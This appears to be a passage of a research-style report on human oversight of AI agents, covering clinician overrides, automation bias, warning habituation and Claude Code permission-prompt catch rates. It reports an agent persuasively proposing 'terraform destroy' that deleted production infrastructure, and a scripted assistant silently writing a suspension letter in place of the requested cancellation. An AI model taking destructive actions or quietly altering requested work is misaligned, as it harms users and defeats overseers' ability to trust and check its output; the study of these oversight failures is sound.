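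Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the company Altitude argue in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) that a clinician's override of a computer's recommendation is among the most valuable data the system can collect, because an expert has compared the recommendation with what they know about the patient and chosen something else. Many people in medicine treat such overrides as failures. But the patient may have told the doctor something that isn't in the chart, such as that they aren't taking their tablets, or an experienced doctor may reject a heart-failure drug because of the patient's potassium level.

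Operators can know things that an agent doesn't. The company may have printed every invoice, or the folder may belong to a client who has asked for it to be deleted. An agent that kept arguing in these cases would waste the operator's time.

But Singh and colleagues don't treat all overrides alike. They sort them by cause:

- the clinician has information that the system lacks;
- the clinician has the same information and disagrees;
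- the clinician agrees but doesn't have the time, staff or tools;
- an institutional rule requires something else;
- the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

Only the first two reflect an informed judgement that the recommendation is wrong for this patient. Singh and colleagues illustrate lack of confidence with a nurse practitioner, two years out of training, who knows that guidelines recommend the heart-failure drug but has never started a patient on it. He refers the patient to a cardiologist to avoid the risk. Nobody labels such an override at the time, so the system has to infer the cause from patterns across many decisions. Singh and colleagues have not yet reported testing whether it can. An agent that sees a single "go ahead anyway" has much less evidence for inferring the cause.

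Whether an agent is being paternalistic also depends on whether it is repeating an objection or supplying a missing fact. A doctor who urges a patient for the third time to reconsider an operation is putting pressure on them, but a doctor who mentions that a new scan shows something different is not, even if the patient has already made up their mind. Similarly, an agent can accept that the operator has rejected its advice and still tell them that the folder now contains invoices.

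The charge of paternalism is also weaker when other people would bear the loss. A patient who leaves hospital against medical advice mostly risks their own health, whereas an operator may be deleting records that belong to customers or students.

### Refusing medical advice

Hospital patients overrule expert advice when they leave before their doctor thinks they should. These discharges "against medical advice" make up as many as 1 in 50 hospital discharges, according to *A step-by-step approach to patients leaving against medical advice* (Trépanier, Laguë and Dorimain, 2022), a review of 34 papers. The refusal doesn't show whether the patient understands what they are refusing. To help make it an informed refusal, the doctor is supposed to explain the benefits of finishing the treatment and the risks of leaving, including death or permanent disability where those are possible, leave time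 for questions, and confirm that the patient understands.

The American Medical Association and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, both cited in *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent*, want doctors to record a patient's refusal of treatment as carefully as consent. They recommend recording the proposed treatment, the risks of going without it, the patient's reasons and confirmation that the patient had the capacity to decide.

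Practice falls well short of this. In the studies that Trépanier and colleagues reviewed, doctors documented the patient's capacity in about 20–60% of files and a discussion of risks in about 60–70%. *Cases of Left Against Medical Advice from the Emergency Department* reports that only 15.1% of records at an emergency department in Kathmandu included a written note of the complications staff had explained. The rest held only a signed, pre-printed form. Some of those doctors will have explained the risks without recording it, but the files don't show which ones. Experts in the review agree that a signed form alone doesn't establish capacity or guarantee legal protection.

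Patients also leave for reasons that have little to do with the medical risk, including long waits, family obligations, money and dissatisfaction with the service. A parent who leaves because nobody else can collect the children may understand their own illness well or poorly, and the decision to leave is weak evidence either way.

*Do Patients Refusing Transport Remember Descriptions of Risks* (Schmidt et al., 1998) provides some direct evidence about what people take in when they refuse. It reports telephone interviews with 256 people in a large urban area who had refused to go by ambulance after paramedics assessed them. The paramedics' routine was to explain the risks aloud and leave written instructions. Only 22% of those interviewed remembered an explanation of risks, and 55% remembered receiving the instructions. About a quarter said they hadn't fully understood their condition or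 circumstances when they refused, and 18% said they would take the ambulance in the same situation.

Memory is an imperfect measure of understanding, because someone can follow an explanation and forget it within a week. Some paramedics may also have skipped the explanation. But the log entry "paramedic explained risks, patient refused" would look the same for all 256 people, including those who later said they hadn't understood.

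After the refusals, hospitals admitted 6% of the group for the same problem, and no one died unexpectedly. A poorly informed refusal can still turn out fine, which is one reason good outcomes are a poor test of understanding.

Trépanier and colleagues also take the worry about paternalism seriously. They advise doctors to support the patient's choice and work out an alternative plan, even if it is worse than the original. They warn against aggressive persuasion because one in five patients who leave against advice are reluctant to come back, thinking they angered the staff. An operator who finds an agent tiresome may likewise turn off its prompts. When an operator overrides an agent's advice, it is often better for the agent to help with the operator's plan while making sure the operator has the facts the plan depends on.

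### Drug-safety alerts

Clinicians who prescribe by computer see warnings when a prescription might interact with another drug, trigger an allergy or exceed a safe dose. They can usually dismiss these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers who checked the overrides against patient records and guidelines judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. This share depended heavily on the type of alert. Reviewers judged at least 63.4% of drug-allergy overrides appropriate in every study that assessed them, but between 0% and 95% of drug-interaction overrides.

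An override can be appropriate without being informed, because a clinician can be right without having read the alert, particularly if most alerts are useless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for medications whose alerts clinicians often overrode and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have ignored 354 irrelevant alerts and built up an excellent record of overrides without understanding any of the alerts. The sample deliberately favoured alerts that clinicians tend to dismiss, so the 7.3% figure doesn't describe alerts in general.

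The stated reasons aren't always reliable either. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where staff had already removed many of the pointless alerts. To override a serious interaction alert, the clinician had to choose a reason from a list, such as "Will monitor as recommended". Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient, but the charts showed monitoring in only 43 of those cases (35.5%).

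Some of those clinicians probably meant to order the test and forgot. Others may have picked whichever option would close the window. In 80 of the 496 cases, the clinician chose "Other" and left the explanation blank. Requiring operators to select a reason before every deletion could produce similar results. A reason like "the accounting system has copies" is more useful than a promise to monitor because someone can check it straight away instead of having to wait.

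The alert studies also include a possible case of dismissal from habit. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* looked at 4,120 alerts about drugs that can be risky for patients with poor kidney function. The 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average. Reviewers examined 289 of the overrides and considered only 29.4% appropriate. Frequent exposure may have taught the prescribers with the most alerts to stop reading them, but they may also have treated different patients.

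If people dismiss warnings too easily, an obvious remedy is to make dismissal harder. Strom and colleagues (2010) tried this in a randomized trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The trial covered orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together greatly increase the risk of bleeding. Penn Medicine explains that a soft stop only shows a warning, while a hard stop blocks the order. Strom's team used a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

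The trial randomized nearly 2,000 clinicians. The team counted a response as desirable if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the comparison group, where pharmacists intervened as usual.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. Four patients in the hard-stop group had received one of the drugs later than they needed it, although none came to harm. The same board had initially rejected the study because it thought the hard stop was so obviously effective that it would be unethical to deny it to the comparison group.

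The drug combination is generally dangerous but right for some patients, including some with HIV, and the block delayed treatment for people who needed it. The team had counted how often clinicians backed down, which doesn't show whether they understood the risk to their patient, because a clinician may give up only because the form is annoying.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported a benefit to prescribing. It mentions the delays in Strom's Philadelphia trial as an exception, so the trial shouldn't be taken as a case against warnings. Most deletions can also wait longer than a patient who needs an antibiotic. But some are urgent, such as removing an accidentally published password, and a rule that made every override difficult would slow those down too.

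### Overruling the machine for other reasons

People also reject advice because of how they feel about its source. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's predictions or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

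An operator whose agent broke a test in the morning may dismiss its sound warning about a folder that afternoon. The override would then reflect the agent's earlier mistake, and the operator might know nothing about the folder.

Small changes to an agent's plan can be just as hard to interpret. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. An operator who changes one detail of a proposed clean-up and accepts the rest may have examined the whole plan, or may just feel more comfortable with it after changing it.

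Some people reject good advice because someone is watching. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, asked 220 people to identify blurred images. After answering, they saw a recommendation from an AI system they knew was right 85% of the time, and could change their answer to match it. Almog told half of them that a researcher would review their use of the AI on a short video call at the end. The review did not affect their pay, but this group followed the AI less often than the others, by 4.5 percentage points, and their final accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9% for the others.

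Participants gave up the recommendation in 4.5% of rounds, which lowered their accuracy by 2.7 points. Almog calculated from those two changes that the answers they chose instead must have been right only about 25% of the time. Participants overrode good advice with guesses, apparently because they didn't want to look dependent on a machine. A programmer sharing a screen with colleagues might do the same with an agent's warning.

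Experts with real responsibilities can also be poor at choosing when to override advice. Almog cites a study of an American bail court in which 90% of judges did worse on average than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, even though they had authority, experience and presumably some reason for each decision.

These studies are about predictions and images, and none involved a destructive action. But they give reason not to assume that someone who confidently overrules an agent knows more than the agent does.

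### What happens when the next approval is wrong

No published experiment appears to have tested how well people understand a destructive action they approve after overruling an agent's objection. The closest is another part of Yang's study, which had 360 participants in July 2026. They managed a fictional investment in a startup and worked with a scripted AI assistant on a letter promoting it. When a lead investor then withdrew $6,000, the participants decided to pull out completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

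For 60 of the participants, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and didn't mention the change. The whole letter was on the screen, and participants could approve it, hold it or ask for changes. Forty-five approved and sent it. Afterwards, 11 of them said they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they now preferred a suspension, but Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so they may have noticed the change and agreed with it, or adopted the letter's position later. Participants gave this assistant about the same low rating for questioning their decision as they gave one that had done what they asked.

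In other groups the assistant openly challenged the decision before writing anything. Between 47% and 60% of these participants ended up sending a letter, compared with 88% of those whose assistant complied at once. Every letter sent by the challenged groups was a proper cancellation, because the script always produced a correct letter once a participant repeated the instruction. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether people who have overruled an open objection pay closer attention to what they approve next, or whether they would have caught a wrong letter.

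Hossain and colleagues varied what an approval prompt displayed, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared case-by-case human approval with an automated system and with rules that users set in advance. Neither study tested the effect of an earlier objection from the agent.

A direct test would be fairly simple. An agent would warn one group of the exact loss, warn another about something unrelated and give a third no warning. Everyone would then see the same destructive command and say what it would delete before deciding whether to approve it. The share of approvers in each group who answered correctly could replace the invented numbers in the example above.

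## Automation bias and why people accept a machine's proposal

Grigorev lost his course platform after accepting his agent's proposal to run `terraform destroy`. This may be an example of automation bias, which includes both following a system's recommendations without checking them and missing problems the system doesn't flag. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits. Recent experiments have found it in people who take advice from language models, including doctors trained to evaluate that advice.

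### How a proposal replaces a check

Someone who deletes files by hand has to work out what to delete, which usually means looking at the files. When an agent proposes the deletion, that work seems to have been done already, and the operator only has to accept or reject the proposal. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Here the heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to treat the proposal as a sign that somebody has looked at the files.

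An operator who accepts a machine's proposal without checking it may never see the fact that would have changed their mind. Grigorev accepted the agent's argument for using Terraform, so he had no reason to open the state file, where he would have found the production infrastructure listed.

People accept a machine's proposal more often when checking it is hard work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more as an answer gets harder to confirm independently. This is a problem for commands such as `terraform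 destroy`, whose effects an operator can't judge from the prompt alone.

### Commission, omission and complacency

A person makes an error of commission when they follow wrong advice without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't point it out. Grigorev may have made both. He accepted a harmful command, and he didn't notice the agent unpacking the archive that replaced the state file, which was an error of omission if the agent didn't point this out. Agents make errors of omission more likely when they ask for approval of only some commands, because an operator can come to assume that the other commands are safe.

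Complacency is a related problem with monitoring. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) uses the term when people supervising an automated system detect its failures less well than they would if they were doing the task by hand. This happens mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. For example, an operator is complacent if they answer email while an agent works and miss a bad command scrolling past. If they read the command and accept it because the agent recommended it, they are showing automation bias.

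Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention, and many errors of omission fit either description. A person can also look straight at contradicting information without attending to it. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy. An operator distracted by email might do better with less other work, whereas one who is reading the prompt needs an easier way to check the command.

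### The flight-simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computerized aid. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching a map and some gauges, and had to press a button whenever they passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

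The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for those who had never had an aid. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Participants followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Participants underrated the aid but still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. They guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Both types of error were more common among people who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges.

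Over all 100 events, the group with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses and the group without it 83.68, so participants would have done worse by ignoring the aid altogether. The published summary's statement that people without the aid outperformed those who had it is true of the events the aid missed.

Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students. Three made no significant difference: adding a second crew member to help watch the instruments, displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and training people that they must verify each instruction. Explaining errors of commission and omission beforehand reduced errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the standard training, but had no effect on omissions.

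The participants were students pressing buttons in a laboratory, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. Even so, the results suggest that a line in a permission prompt asking the operator to check the command would probably help little.

### Wrong advice from language models

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each problem, a hidden instruction made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. Using the assistant was optional, and in the first experiment, with 359 participants, those with access used it on just over half of the problems.

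When people consulted the assistant, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without an assistant solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with one solved 71.0% of the problems for which it had the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one. Both of these figures include problems on which they never consulted it.

Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. An operator may therefore feel sure about a command only because the agent's proposal sounded right.

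*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial held in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers gave one group error-free recommendations and inserted serious errors into three of the other group's six.

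Reviewers scored each doctor's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of these diagnoses the doctors would have got right by themselves. Part of the gap may come from the good advice that one group didn't get. Other studies make that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided, although correct advice helped them a great deal. In a randomized study of 457 clinicians, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, a systematically biased AI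 system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

People may not be able to tell afterwards whether the advice helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* studied 185 medical students, who became more accurate overall after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy hadn't changed, so they could sense that the AI had affected their answers, but apparently not whether it had helped or hurt.

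### How much expertise and training protect people

Experts follow wrong advice less often than beginners, but they can still follow it often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, even though they had the image in front of them and could evidently interpret it.

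Other studies of experts have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. The result depended on whether they put the sample above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of that line 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The 7% isn't directly comparable with Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or already agreed with the expert.

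*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets' training and experience may have made them less willing to accept wrong advice without making them more willing to accept right advice.

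The pathologists and the cadets had both committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. This may help explain their low rates, since a person who already has an answer can compare the advice with it. Operators usually see an agent's proposal first and may never form a separate view of what the command should delete.

Automation bias may also depend on what participants have at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covered 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. Five of those nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing tasks close to their real jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. An operator working on their own system is more like those experts, but the radiologists were also doing a familiar task, so expertise doesn't guarantee a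 careful check.

A general course is probably less useful than a signal about the case at hand. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, who could consult six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a coloured traffic light based on ratings from three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. It isn't clear from the trial which part of the display helped, but only the traffic light indicated which recommendations to doubt.

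### Time pressure, accountability and track record

Time pressure does not always make people follow bad advice more often. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 participants had either 30 seconds per problem or no time limit. Those who consulted the assistant followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. The pathologists also gave up correct judgements at about the same rate with and without time pressure, though their errors were larger when they were rushed.

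The time limit did make it harder to replace bad advice with a right answer. Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer rejected it and solved the problem themselves 19.7% of the time, but only 6.2% of the time under time pressure. An operator has an easier task, because they can refuse a deletion without knowing the right command.

Rewards and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. An operator has plenty of incentive to avoid deleting the wrong database, but usually gets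 the feedback too late. An operator who approves a hundred harmless commands doesn't learn whether they would have caught a harmful one.

Accountability has mixed effects. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who personally felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Being watched can also lead people to reject good advice, as participants in Almog's experiment did when they expected a researcher to review their use of AI.

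A good track record is a reason to trust a system, but that trust makes its rare mistakes more dangerous. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were considerably more likely to follow the assistant's wrong answers. In the mammography study, the ten correct suggestions at the start may have had a similar effect, but every group received them, so the size of any effect is unknown. Operators can also pay less attention to prompts after a long run of harmless ones, a separate process called habituation.

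The agent's track record alone doesn't explain why Grigorev accepted its proposal, because he had seen it create unwanted duplicates earlier that evening. He knew by then that the missing state file had caused them, so he may not have counted them against the agent's judgement.

### Why an explanation can make things worse

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people catch more of an AI system's bad advice when it explains itself. It seems reasonable to expect this, because a bad explanation should look wrong. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI system was about as accurate as they were, so blindly following it would gain them little. Some participants saw only its answer and its confidence, while others also saw highlighted words or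 a written argument.

People working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone, but the AI's explanations did not significantly improve the results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains on right answers and the losses on wrong ones roughly cancelled out.

Language models can write more fluent explanations, but these have the same weakness. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and people's average accuracy did not improve. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide. An operator who spends a minute on a permission prompt may therefore be reading the agent's argument without learning anything about the command.

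*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a somewhat better result, with explanations raising the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. There was therefore no evidence that explanations helped people recognize bad advice.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier studies used explanations that saved people little effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In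 harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, explanations reduced these errors. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to understand, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned more money.

This makes overreliance partly a choice about effort, which a designer can influence by making the advice easier to check. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They think most tasks don't allow easy verification, however good the explanation is. In the study of 457 clinicians, for example, image-based explanations did not significantly protect people from wrong advice.

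An experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), summarized in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), also fits this view. Explanations from a language model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies, both of which gave them something to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring a justification by whether it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Another option is to force people to think before they accept advice, but Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in an earlier study this also made people follow less of the good advice.

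Claude Code argued for `terraform destroy` with a persuasive explanation. A list of the resources to be deleted would have been less persuasive but much easier to check. Proposed deletions are also easier to check than many medical diagnoses. Planning a clean-up of a hundred cloud resources is hard, like solving a large maze, but someone who knows the system can easily spot a production database on a list of things to delete.

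### When following the machine is reasonable

Because people don't have time to check everything, deferring to a system that is usually right may be a good use of their time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be the best strategy, and their results show that the system doesn't always have to be very accurate to help. In their second experiment, participants without a time limit got 51.9% of problems right with the assistant available and 46.9% without it, even though the assistant was wrong about half of the time. The problems were hard enough that many people would have got them wrong anyway.

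Whether an operator should check depends on more than how often the agent is wrong. If a check would always catch a mistake, it is worth making when it costs less than the expected loss from skipping it:

*expected loss = chance that the proposal is wrong × cost of the mistake*

Suppose an agent is wrong once in 100 proposals and a check takes five minutes. If a bad edit takes half an hour to repair, skipping the check loses 0.3 minutes on average, so the operator should skip it. If a bad deletion would destroy 200 hours of work, skipping the check loses two hours on average, so the operator should check, even though the agent is just as reliable as before. An operator who has sensibly stopped checking edits can easily carry the habit over to a deletion, particularly since irreversible actions are rare.

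A single bad outcome can't show whether someone's reliance on advice was reasonable. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if following the advice was a sensible policy given what the person could expect. If an operator approves a bad command after carefully checking an inaccurate list, their reliance was inappropriate by outcome but may have been appropriate by strategy.

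Researchers can better distinguish people who judge advice from people who simply accept it by giving the same people both right and wrong advice. Someone who follows 90% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong advice is using the system well, while someone who follows 90% of both isn't telling them apart, even if their results look good when the system is right.

| Study and condition | Followed right advice | Did not override wrong advice | Difference (percentage points) |
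|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, no explanations | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 |

A small difference means that people rarely distinguished good advice from bad, but this is a fault only if they could have done so with reasonable effort. In Skitka's flight task they could, because accurate gauges were on the same screen, although the joystick task competed for their attention. The students had good reason to check the gauges when the aid prompted them, but much less reason to obey the aid when it conflicted with the gauges.

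The same reasoning applies to Claude Code's users, who approve the vast majority of its permission prompts. If nearly all of the proposed commands are safe, a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Researchers therefore can't tell from the approval rate alone whether users are judging the commands well or approving them without any judgement. To find out, they have to show users some dangerous commands and count how many the users refuse.

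## How often people catch a dangerous command at the approval prompt

In 2026 Anthropic tested 1,053 people at Claude Code's permission prompt, and only 13.6% refused a dangerous command. One likely reason is that they had become habituated after many harmless prompts. Researchers had found signs of habituation to consent dialogs and browser warnings years before anyone was supervising AI agents.

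### Habituation to dialogs and warnings

*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the request was polite or the button labels presented the decision as voluntary, and more likely when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell suspect that licence agreements, which block a program until the user accepts, had trained people to accept anything similar without reading it. If so, people may already be habituated to the first permission prompt they see, because it resembles dialogs they have dismissed for years.

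The evidence from browser warnings is more mixed. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used Chrome and Firefox data to study how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users clicked past only 7.2% of Firefox's warnings about sites carrying malicious software, but 70.2% of Chrome's warnings that the browser could not verify a site's identity.

Chrome showed this identity warning for several problems with a site's certificate, the file that is supposed to prove who runs the site. The most common problem, an untrusted issuer, accounted for 56% of the warnings. Users clicked past 81.8% of these, about half the time within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6% of the warnings. Users clicked past 57.4% of these and took longer to do so, about half the time within 2.7 seconds.

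Akhawe and Felt think this pattern fits warning fatigue. But a site with an untrusted certificate triggers the warning on every visit, so some users may instead have learned that it was harmless there. As Akhawe and Felt point out, someone who clicks past a warning may have ignored it or made an informed decision that it was a false alarm.

Malkin and Egelman (2018) report in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* that improved designs had led more people to heed browser warnings, although many still didn't understand them.

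People seem more likely to habituate to permission prompts than to browser warnings. A browser shows a warning when it detects something suspicious, but Claude Code in Manual mode shows a prompt before most commands, whether or not anything is wrong. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. The company thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click by reflex. That would be rubber-stamping, or approving without a review that could have led to a refusal.

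An approval rate doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous commands. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9% of prompts, 0.1 percentage points less than someone who approves everything. Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would match the 97% approval rate of Claude Code's users but catch, on average, only 3% of the dangerous commands.

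If danger is that rare, Claude Code's users must have other reasons for most of their refusals. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they intervene while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

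Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinize plans more closely than single commands. They probably do, since it would be hard to object to so many plans without reading them. But a plan also contains many choices that a user might want to change, whereas a command to run the tests gives them little to disagree with. To compare attention fairly, researchers would need to plant equally serious mistakes in plans and commands.

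Many commands never reach a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that allowed some terminal commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every terminal command and another 43% had rules such as `python:*`, which lets the agent run any Python program. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent, because a Python program can delete a folder just as a terminal command can. At some point, 62% of users had used bypass mode or answered "don't ask again" to a terminal command.

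The catch rate at the prompt therefore overstates how much protection approval gives. Leaving aside commands that an operator interrupts:

*share of dangerous commands stopped = share that reach a prompt × catch rate at the prompt*

If half of all dangerous commands reach a prompt and the operator catches 13.6% of those, the operator stops 6.8% of all dangerous commands. Incident reports suggest that whether a command reaches a prompt matters in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 of which involved users who had switched the prompts off.

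### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly by planting a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

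The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
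| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only about 5% of those it allowed, the group for which a second check would have been most useful. The 5% figure is based on six refusals, which is a small number to rely on. If both the tester and the reviewer had needed to approve each command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), six more than the reviewer stopped alone.

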